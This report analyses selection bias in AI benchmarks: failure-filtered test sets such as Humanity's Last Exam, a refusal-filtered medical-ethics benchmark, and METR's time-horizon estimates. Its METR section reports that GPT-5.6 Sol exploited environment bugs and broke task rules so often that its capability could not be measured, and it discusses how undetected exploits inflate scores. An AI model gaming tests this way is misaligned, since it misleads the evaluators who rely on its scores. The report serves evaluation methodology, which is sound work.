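S becomes a collider if the reviewers change their rule slightly and keep a fifth of the stronger model's successes and a tenth of the weaker model's, because X and D then both affect S. There is now selection bias under both the structural definition and Kenah's. The odds ratio doubles to 8, but the scores become 44.4% and 9.1%. Their gap of 35.4 points is closer to the true 30 than the 19.5 points under the even-handed rule. An evaluator therefore can't use the presence of a collider to judge which of two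 samples has the more accurate gap.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives gaps and errors in percentage points. The gap for the problems that F failed is N's score minus F's. "Kind" means a problem's difficulty (easy or hard) or its subject (algebra or geometry). For the reused filter run, D^x is the attempt that the evaluator scored.

Under the structural definition, only the lost runs count as selection bias, and they cause a smaller error than either version of the filter. The classification by Lu, Cole and colleagues differs from Mathur and Shpitser's only in the last two rows, where the choice of model affects retention directly or through the result.

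| Retention rule | Gap in pool | Gap in sample | Structural definition | Kenah | Lu, Cole and colleagues | Mathur and Shpitser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard tasks | 17.5 | 25 | No bias | Bias, but none given kind | Type 2: +7.5 | Net-external: +7.5 |
| Mostly hard tasks, equal gaps | 20 | 20 | No bias | Bias, but none given kind | No bias in the gap | Condition fails, but error is 0 |
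| Problems F failed, fresh runs | 0 | 45 | No bias | Bias, but none given kind | Type 2: +45 | Net-external: +45 |
| Problems F failed, reused run | 0 | 82.5 | No bias | Bias, even given kind | Type 2: +82.5 | Net-external: +82.5 |
| One model's hard runs lost | 0 | 12.9 | Bias | Bias, but none given kind | Type 1: +12.9 | Net-external: +12.9 |
| All failures, a tenth of successes | 30 | 19.5 | No bias | No bias (odds ratio only) | Type 1: −20.3; type 2: +9.8 | Net-external: −10.5 |

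## Studies of benchmarks filtered by model failures

In the invented pool of algebra and geometry problems, keeping only the problems that one model had failed turned a tie into a 45-point lead for the other model. Measuring this distortion in a real benchmark requires scores for the same models before and after the filter.

### The same models before and after filtering

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four English test sets, then scored all 18 on the examples that remained. Two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

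The filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the numerical representations that a partly trained copy of the filter model gives the items, then removes the items that enough of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until a round removes few items. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of a test set. Phang and colleagues scored copies of the models that were trained separately from those used in the filter, so these were fresh runs in the sense used earlier.

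Stronger filters produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest filter, where guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. On three of the four tests, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the filters got stronger. One possible reason is that weak filters keep the items on which simple shortcuts fail, and weak models rely on those shortcuts.

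Some of the changes in rank could be due to chance. The five best models on the full MNLI set scored within a point of each other, and the strongest filters left all the models with such similar scores that a few items could change the order. But chance should raise ranks as well as lower them. When Phang and colleagues scored each model on the set filtered with that model, its rank never rose, and all but the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, dropped several places. So the filter seems to have put the model used to build it at a particular disadvantage.

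The causal graph and the conclusions are the same as for the problems that model F failed. Under every definition except the structural one, a change in the gap between two models would count as selection bias. An analyst with scores on both the filtered and unfiltered sets can calculate this error by subtracting one gap from the other.

Correcting the error without the full set would require knowing which traits the filter selected on. Annotator agreement may be one of them. Five people labelled each item in the MNLI and SNLI test sets, and stronger filters kept items on which the annotators agreed less. An analyst could reweight the filtered items to restore the original mix of agreement and check whether the original ranking returned. The filter model might not return to its original rank, because items on which people agree can still expose that model's particular weaknesses.

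Low agreement may also be a sign of wrong answer keys, which make up a larger share of a benchmark when it keeps only the items a model fails. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and a model solves 90% of the other 970. If the grader marks the model wrong on all 30 faulty items, the model fails those and 97 sound ones. Keeping only these failures raises the share of faulty items from 3% to 24%. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of their low-agreement items had wrong labels and how many were ambiguous or difficult.

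Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in tests that people had written to defeat a model. For the second and third rounds of one such test, ANLI, the writers worked against RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, as expected if the writers had found questions it reliably gets wrong. Only two of the 18 models had been used to build tests this way, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the method.

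### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test built in the same way, but with several models as the filter. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 public questions. Each question first went to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and questions without images also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who chose the public questions and a private set.

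The first published scores were low:

| Model | Used in the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The four filter models average about 5% and the four outside models about 8%. This gap is weak evidence that the filter was unfair, because three of the outside models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while only one of the filter models is. Grok 2, the outside model that is not a reasoning model, scored lower than three of the filter models.

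The filter models scored above zero because they were answering the questions again. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and chose not to refilter the questions. They describe the low scores as "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Scores have since risen a lot. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%, based on one attempt at each of 2,158 text questions. Models with tools such as web search have scored higher. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists an April 2026 score of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview on all 2,500 questions. Zoom AI also warns that search engines have indexed copies of the test, which may inflate the scores of agents that don't filter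 their search results.

The filter also affects claims about progress, which matter more now than whether GPT-4o is better than Grok 2. Scores have risen from o1's 8% to more than 50%, but o1 is the only one of these models whose failures were used to choose the questions. If the developers had chosen equally difficult questions without testing them on o1, it would probably have scored higher, and the rise would have been somewhat smaller.

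Later models might also share the weaknesses of a filter model from the same company, which would lower their scores on the filtered questions. The Claude models still led in August 2026, which suggests that any such penalty was too small to keep them out of first place. But their lead might have been wider on unfiltered questions.

If the eligible pool is every question the contributors tried, each definition gives the same result as it did for the sets that AFLite filtered. The developers could estimate the size of the error by running both the filter models and outside models on a sample of the roughly 57,000 attempts that did not pass the filter. The log of attempts may contain several versions of the same question, because the developers encouraged contributors to revise questions that a model had answered correctly with faulty reasoning. They also offered prizes of up to $5,000 for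 the best questions. So even the full log would represent the questions experts write to defeat AI models, which may differ from academic questions in general.

The filter may have concentrated wrong answers here too. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The developers later removed errors using audits and public reports, and estimated that experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Not every disagreement is an error, because some answers, as Phan and colleagues point out, rely on a contributor's own experiments or on an obscure old paper that a single reviewer could easily miss.

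Filtering by failure can also make models look overconfident. Suppose a model says it is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If an evaluator keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, and the model gives the same answers again, it will be 80% sure of each answer and wrong every time. Phan and colleagues report calibration errors (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) of 83% to 89% for the four filter models and 73% to 87% for the others. They interpret these figures as a failure to recognise hard questions. That may be largely correct, but some of the error probably comes from how the questions were chosen, especially for the filter models.

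### A filter that keeps successes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own benchmark, *JMedEthicBench*, for filtering bias. The benchmark measures whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Liu and colleagues then gave the questions to five other models and kept the 1,935 that at least two of these models refused to answer.

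A refusal counts as a success on this benchmark, so the filter works in the opposite direction from the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. It drops the questions that at most one filter model refused, which should make those models look safer than they are. Liu and colleagues turned the remaining questions into conversations that lead gradually to a harmful request. They tested models on 2,345 of these conversations, with scores from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

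The filter models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. To look for bias, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from those families with three from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). Only Claude Sonnet 4 was used in the same version for both filtering and evaluation.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against bias, because a model that the filter favoured should score higher than the other models in its family. But the filter could have raised Sonnet 4's score and still left it below Opus 4.1's, if Opus 4.1 is safer by a large enough margin. The comparison also leaves out the third Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which must have scored about 8.0 because the family's average was 8.81. Sonnet 4 therefore scored higher than one of the other Claude models and lower than the other, which is compatible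 with a large bias, a small one or none.

The comparison between groups is hardly more informative. The 15 models from the filter families average about 7.3, and the three outside models average 6.17. A rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models it had little chance of finding one. In an exact version of the test, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if one group scored higher in at least 40 of the 45 pairwise comparisons. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the difference. This interval barely excludes zero and includes an advantage of two points on a ten-point scale. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the low power and say they can't rule out a remaining effect, since the filter models and the evaluated models share training lineage.

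Liu and colleagues also argue that a systematic bias would have put all five families above the outside models, whereas Gemini and DeepSeek were below them. This doesn't follow, because the filter could have raised Gemini's average from, say, 5.2 to the 5.66 it scored and still left it below the outside models' 6.17. Without the Claude and GPT families, the other filter families average 5.96, which is also below the outside models. But Claude and GPT are the two highest-scoring families, so leaving them out selects on the outcome. Liu and colleagues say that both are independently known for strong safety. If so, a comparison between families can't separate their safety from any help the filter gave them.

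Comparing each model's results on different sets of questions would be better. Liu and colleagues did this to test whether models do better on conversations written by their own family. They compared 300 conversations from a model family with 300 from other families, after adjusting for the average score of each model and each question. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude models, and there was no clear difference for Gemini or Qwen.

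The same approach would work for the filter. Liu and colleagues could write conversations based on some of the 1,415 dropped questions and check whether the filter families' lead over the outside models is smaller there. They could also reapply the filter without Sonnet 4's refusals, using only the other four models, and check whether Sonnet 4's score falls relative to the rest.

The dropped questions need checking first, however, because the filter was meant to remove questions that a model may reasonably answer. Some of the 1,415 may be harmless, and others may be harmful requests that most of the filter models wrongly accepted. Only the harmful requests belong in the eligible pool. If there are many of them, there would still be no selection bias under the structural definition, but the benchmark would overstate how safe the models are.

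### Pass-rate filters and difficulty models

Other filters remove items that are too easy as well as items that are too hard. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue that the most informative items are those a model passes about half the time. They created pools of 500 items in each of four areas, ran nine models 40 times on each item, and compared 14 filters with using no filter.

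To place items and models on one scale, they used the Rasch model, in which the chance of passing depends only on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The table shows how many items remained and how well the Rasch model predicted results not used to fit it. A fit of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is no better than predicting a 50% pass rate every time. The filter Wang and colleagues chose keeps an item if at least one of the nine models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. The narrowest filter keeps an item if the average pass rate is between 40% and 60%.

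| Area | No filter: items | Fit | Chosen filter: items | Fit | Narrowest filter: items | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 500 | 0.597 | 293 | 0.397 | 40 | −0.160 |
| Answering harmless requests | 500 | 0.768 | 299 | 0.578 | 64 | −0.182 |
| Following precise instructions | 500 | 0.831 | 183 | 0.353 | 30 | −0.176 |
| Resisting pressure to change a correct answer | 500 | 0.584 | 416 | 0.405 | 113 | 0.470 |

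Wang and colleagues attribute the negative figures to the narrowest filter leaving too few items. Part of the fall probably comes from the measure itself. The full pools contain many items that every model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and a 50% guess is easy to beat on those. Removing them leaves less room to improve on the guess, so a lower figure doesn't prove that the Rasch model describes the remaining items badly. The last area may be an exception because the models' abilities vary about twice as much there, leaving more variation for the Rasch model to predict.

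Filtering is useful despite the lower fit because it removes items that every model always passes. The results can't show how easy those items are, so their estimated difficulties have effectively unlimited margins of error. With the chosen filter, the largest standard error in any area was about 0.4 on the Rasch scale.

Filtering by pass rate can widen or narrow the capability gap. If two models tie on every dropped item, their gap grows by the same factor as the pool shrinks, so keeping 183 of 500 items would turn a 5-point lead into a 13.7-point lead. But the chosen filter also drops any item that some models always pass and the others always fail. The two groups differ by 100 points on such an item, the largest possible gap, so removing many of these items could hide a real difference.

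Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing estimated abilities instead of success rates. If the Rasch model is correct, difficulty is the only item trait that matters, and the cohort condition holds for fresh runs once the analyst conditions on difficulty. The estimates can then correct for a filter that kept too many hard items. The correction fails when models have different strengths, as F and N do in algebra and geometry, because no single difficulty value for an item fits both models.

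They tested how much the scale depends on any one model by leaving out each of the nine in turn and refitting the scale. The abilities changed by at most 0.082 on the Rasch scale. But they had chosen the items using all nine models, and they kept the same items for this test. The test therefore shows that the calibration is stable, but not that the filter treats these nine models the same way as other models. They could check this by leaving each model out of the filter as well. Their records cover all nine models on every item in the four pools, so they could also calculate each capability gap with and without the filter.

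### When the hard subset is the target

Developers of a hard benchmark can reply that they never meant to measure performance on the full pool. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but were more than 20 points apart on the harder SuperGPQA. Adding thousands of questions that both models can answer would make such a difference harder to see.

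This is a good reply when the evaluator's conclusion is only about hard questions. The hard subset is then the eligible pool, and if the evaluator scores all of it, there is no selection bias under any of the definitions. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model can answer questions that need a specialist does not need to include easy ones.

But the reply depends on what "hard" means. It can mean hard for human specialists, or it can mean that a particular set of models got the question wrong in 2024. Either meaning could define the pool, but the second puts those models at a disadvantage by definition. Readers who see a score on Humanity's Last Exam probably have the first in mind. Under that meaning, the sample is missing the specialist questions that o1 could already answer, which matters most when someone compares o1 with another model.

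Phang and colleagues accept that developers can use models to build harder tests. They recommend scoring a wide range of models and not using the filter model's score to judge how hard the test is. They also suggest filtering with a varied group of models so that the filter doesn't disadvantage just one. Humanity's Last Exam partly did this by using six models, but four of them came from OpenAI.

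Developers can also choose hard questions by how well people answer them. Artificial Analysis describes GPQA Diamond as the 198 most challenging GPQA questions, on which experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web. Selecting by human performance does not single out any model by keeping the questions it failed, but it can still change the gap between two models, since one may be better at the kind of question that people find hard.

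## Rescoring the same runs under different exclusion rules

Filters such as the one used to build Humanity's Last Exam remove questions before the scored runs begin. An evaluator can also exclude runs after seeing what the model did in them. In June 2026 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported three very different time horizons for one model from the same runs, depending on how it made this choice.

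### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that several software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid time, for example because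 too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead.

Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's description of the method gives six runs per task, while a note from March 2026 by METR (2026) gives eight as typical. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = α − β log₂ t,

where p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is the fall in the log odds of success each time the task length doubles. When p(t) is 50%, the left side is zero, so

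time horizon = 2^(α/β).

The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that a few families don't dominate the curve.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length are in the sample.

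### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected such rule-breaking more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It therefore also reported results under two other scoring rules.

| Rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
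|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The first figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last figure is almost seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, and two of the estimates and much of the interval around the other are above that limit. METR did conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based that on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

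On any single task, discarding runs always gives a success rate between the other two. Let r be the share of runs that break the rules, and h the success rate among the rest. The three rules give:

- Failures: (1 − r)h
- Discarded: h
- Successes: (1 − r)h + r

Let r be the share of runs that break the rules and h the success rate among the rest. Discarding the rule-breaking runs gives a success rate rh higher than counting them as failures, and counting them as successes raises it by a further r(1 − h). Suppose that four of six runs on a task break the rules, and that one of the other two succeeds and one fails. The success rate is 17% if the four count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 83% if they count as successes. If all six break the rules, the rate is 0% if they count as failures and 100% if they count as successes, while discarding them leaves no data.

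METR had this problem on several of its most informative long tasks. Models often behave the same way each time they try a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. If rule-breaking is similarly repetitive, discarding the runs that break rules will often remove a whole task instead of one or two of its runs.

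Losing long tasks matters so much because they show how quickly success falls with length. Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, which gives log odds of 1.39. If the log odds fall by 0.5 with each doubling of length, the horizon is about 14 hours. If they fall by 0.25, it is about 93 hours, and if they fall by 0.15, about 1,200 hours. An evaluator with few results on long tasks can't easily tell these slopes apart, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval after discarding exceeds five years of full-time work.

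### Redefining success and removing runs

Every run stays in the sample (S = 1) whether rule-breaking is counted as failure or as success. The choice changes the meaning of D, success on the task, and one of the resulting horizons is more than 20 times the other. Because the choice excludes no runs, it creates no selection bias under either the structural definition or Kenah's.

The lower figure is the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes within the rules half the time, given how often it breaks them. In the higher figure, every task on which the model broke the rules also counts as a success. That makes the higher figure a poor measure of programming ability, since finding a loophole may take much less skill than the task was meant to require.

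Discarding runs does change S. Let R be 1 if a run breaks the rules, so that the evaluator keeps only runs with R = 0. If both the model and the length of the task affect R, a comparison of two models contains the path

X → R ← C → D,

where C is task length. R is a collider, and the evaluator has conditioned on it. This is selection bias under the structural definition, as in the earlier calculation where one provider cut off its model's hard runs. A raw comparison of the surviving runs gives the net treatment difference.

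Adjusting for difficulty corrected the earlier calculation. A time horizon already adjusts for task length, because the curve gives the success rate at each length. Discarding the rule-breaking runs would therefore not distort the time horizon if only the model and task length affected both rule-breaking and success, and if enough runs remained at every length.

Whether Kenah's cohort condition holds given length depends on what D means for the discarded runs. These runs all count as failures or all count as successes, depending on how rule-breaking is scored. Either way, retention depends on the result, so the remaining runs can't be expected to reproduce the other two horizons. They could only estimate how often the model would have succeeded if it had stayed within the rules.

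For that outcome, the condition requires that a model be no more likely to break the rules on runs it would otherwise have failed than on runs it would have passed. A model that takes any shortcut it notices might meet this condition, but one that looks for a loophole only when it gets stuck would not. Discarding the second model's rule-breaking runs would make it look better than it is.

The case-control condition does not help here. It is unlikely to hold when one model breaks the rules far more often than the others. Even if it did, it would preserve only an odds ratio, and estimating a horizon requires the success rates.

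### Events after treatment starts

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or add another one. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that harmonises drug regulation, calls these intercurrent events. They occur after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

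ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. A cancer patient who switches treatments has had an intercurrent event, whereas a patient whose trial ended before the outcome occurred has missing data. By the same reasoning, a run lost when the test machine crashes is missing data, but a run that breaks the rules is not, because the evaluator knows what happened and has to decide how to count it.

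The guideline describes five ways to make that decision. The last column of the table applies them to AI runs.

| Strategy | In a clinical trial | For a run that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Composite variable | Count stopping the drug because of side effects as a failure | Count the run as a failure |
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whatever else they took | Accept whatever score the run received |
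| Hypothetical | Ask what would have happened without the event | Ask what would have happened within the rules |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event | Study only tasks on which the models would not break the rules |
| While on treatment | Use measurements from before the event | Score the work done before the model broke the rules |

METR's standard rule is a composite strategy. Counting rule-breaking attempts as successes is close to a treatment policy strategy, though an attempt to exploit a bug might not produce a passing score.

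Discarding the runs most resembles the principal stratum strategy, but ICH warns against confusing the two. A principal stratum consists of patients who *would*, or would not, have an event under a given treatment. Selecting the patients who actually had the event leaves different kinds of patients in each treatment group, so comparing the groups mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients. An evaluator who discards each model's rule-breaking runs has the same problem, because the remaining runs may cover different tasks for each model.

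An evaluator who runs both models on every task can get closer to a principal stratum by keeping only the tasks on which neither model broke the rules in any run. This is an approximation, since a model might break the rules on a seventh attempt after six clean ones. The filter would also remove some of the long tasks that METR most needed. ICH recommends reporting what proportion of patients are in the stratum, and an evaluator could report what share of tasks remains at each length.

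The guideline offers some support for METR's standard rule. It says that being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that a patient can't achieve a good outcome. Likewise, a model that uses a loophole may have been unable to find a real solution. The inference is weaker for models, since a model may use a loophole only because it is quicker. Counting such runs as failures could then understate the model's ability, which is a concern when the evaluator wants to know whether it is capable of dangerous work.

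ICH also asks researchers to choose the effect they are estimating before they design the trial. METR was already counting rule-breaking as failure before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't have picked that rule because of the model's result. The 11.3-hour estimate still depends on how well METR detects rule-breaking. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. Any run that succeeds by breaking the rules undetected counts as a legitimate success.

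### Success within the rules as a potential outcome

Many readers will most want to know how often GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded if it had followed the rules. This resembles the quantity that Mathur and Shpitser define for a sample in which everyone is made to stay, which this report applied earlier to tasks that a model refuses. But a potential outcome requires a specified intervention, and "if it had followed the rules" could refer to several.

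The evaluator could fix the bug so that the exploit no longer works, or rewrite the instructions. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model breaks the rules, but a stricter prompt might also change how the model approaches the problem. OpenAI could train the model to follow rules more reliably, but that would produce a different model, and so a different value of X. Or the evaluator could keep rerunning the task until a run followed the rules.

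Only the last of these is sure to give h, the success rate after discarding. Repeating a run until R = 0 is equivalent to conditioning on R = 0, and it works only if the model sometimes follows the rules on that task.

The other interventions can give different answers even when the original records are identical. Suppose that 40% of a model's runs on some task break the rules, 30% succeed within them and 30% fail within them. The three scoring rules give 30%, 50% and 70%. Here are two models that would both produce these records:

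| | Why it breaks the rules | Success rate once the bug is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First model | It has tried to solve the task and failed | 30% |
| Second model | It notices the bug at random, before trying to solve the task | 50% |

Without the bug, the first model's rule-breaking runs would all have failed, so counting them as failures gives the right answer. Half of the second model's would have succeeded, so discarding them is right. The evaluator can't tell from pass or fail results which model they have. They might be able to tell from the transcripts, if those show whether the model tried to solve the task before it used the bug.

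ICH has a similar reservation about some hypothetical strategies. It accepts that regulators may want to know how patients would have fared if a rescue medication had been unavailable, since that is a definite condition. But it says that the effect if every patient had been able to continue treatment is "not well-defined without a thorough discussion of the hypothetical conditions". By this standard, success after a particular bug has been fixed is well defined, but success "if the model had been willing to follow the rules" is well defined only if the evaluator says what would have made it willing.

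Unlike medical researchers, evaluators can fix the task and run the model again. METR says it often has to restart runs anyway because of broken infrastructure or faulty tasks. A rerun might reveal another loophole, but each repair would leave fewer runs whose scoring is disputed.

### Human times from successful attempts

The other axis of METR's curve, the human time for each task, also comes from a selected sample. In the first version of the suite, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. METR's averages leave out the time people spent on failed attempts.

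Basing task times on successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are if people tend to give up on attempts that are taking a long time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares a task that takes people from one to 10 hours with another that takes from one to 100. If both times were based on successful attempts, they would be about the same.

To see why, suppose that all times within each range are equally likely and that everyone gives up after 10 hours. Only 1 in 11 attempts at the second task would succeed, and the successful times would have the same distribution as those for the first task, with a geometric mean of 4.8 hours. If everyone had finished, the second task's geometric mean would have been 39 hours.

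In a January 2026 note, METR explains that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the question. It also acknowledges that survival analysis would give longer task times. That method treats a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours.

METR's reason is sound for some failures. Someone who misreads an instruction and submits the wrong file after an hour has shown little about how long the task takes. If failure were unrelated to how long people would have needed, leaving out the failures would not distort the times, and counting every failure as a sign of a long task would overcorrect.

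*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much these choices matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, so a two-hour horizon would become 2.6 to 2.9 hours. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler also allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would have a much larger effect. It would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

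### Why the trend barely changes

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor. Correcting this shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Raising all horizons by 28% to 47% adds 0.36 to 0.56 of a doubling. With a doubling time of four months, models would have reached any given horizon about six to ten weeks earlier than the chart shows.

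The level therefore matters for judging whether a model can do a day's work, but much less for judging how fast models are improving. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different error. Moss estimates that METR overstates the horizons for 80% success by about a factor of ten because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Correcting the horizons would change forecasts of when models reach a given level by no more than about a year.

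An error that grows with task length would change the slope. People failed much more often on the longer tasks, so it is a little surprising that counting failed attempts did not change the slope more. ErnestScribbler also says that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would be another bias of this kind, but the available data could not test this.

Suppose METR's times are right for a typical engineer on 15-minute tasks, but its 16-hour tasks would take that engineer 32 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Going from 15 minutes to 16 hours takes six doublings, or two years at four months each. The typical engineer's times would double seven times in those two years, so the true doubling time would be 3.4 months. That is 14% shorter, a larger change than in any variation ErnestScribbler tried.

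Assigning people to tasks at random would not entirely solve this problem as long as METR times only successful attempts. Nearly everyone succeeds at an easy task, but mostly skilled people succeed at a hard one. Success is a common effect of the person's skill and the task's difficulty, so skill and difficulty become associated among successful attempts even if they were unrelated among all attempts. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know who made each attempt, including the failed ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test the bias.

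Equal ratios between horizons may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models using a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to relate log human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

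Their method predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. It mainly changed the estimates for GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while the strongest models' curves were almost the same under every method. They do not dispute the exponential growth. But they assume the human times are accurate, so their results can't show how much of the flat region comes from errors in those times.

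### Longer tasks and missing models

Selection by success is only part of the problem for the longest tasks. In the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, people's times were available for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The other 26 times are estimates, which don't depend on which attempts succeeded. But an expert may misjudge how long a task would take, and counting failed attempts can't correct that.

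The chart also leaves out some models. When METR moved to the new suite, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the agent software, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. For newer models, METR publishes a horizon once it has an estimate it considers reliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so GPT-5.6 Sol is not on it.

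A model that often breaks the rules is harder to measure, so it is less likely to appear on the chart. Leaving out such models could distort the trend if they were unusually capable or unusually weak for their release dates. If METR is right that GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the state of the art, leaving it out made little difference.

METR published a new version of the chart on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that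 take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that longer tasks might not follow the roughly straight line between log human time and difficulty that they found in the suite then in use.

The open-ended tasks address a different kind of selection, since the original suite included only tasks that a program could score. If the eligible pool is all AI research work, the suite selected tasks by how easy they are to check, which also affects how well models do. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics problems with checkable answers, so models probably do worse on the tasks left out.

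The new results fit that expectation. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. They did rate newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. A horizon of a working week on checkable tasks is therefore probably too high for AI research as a whole, even if METR measured every human time correctly.

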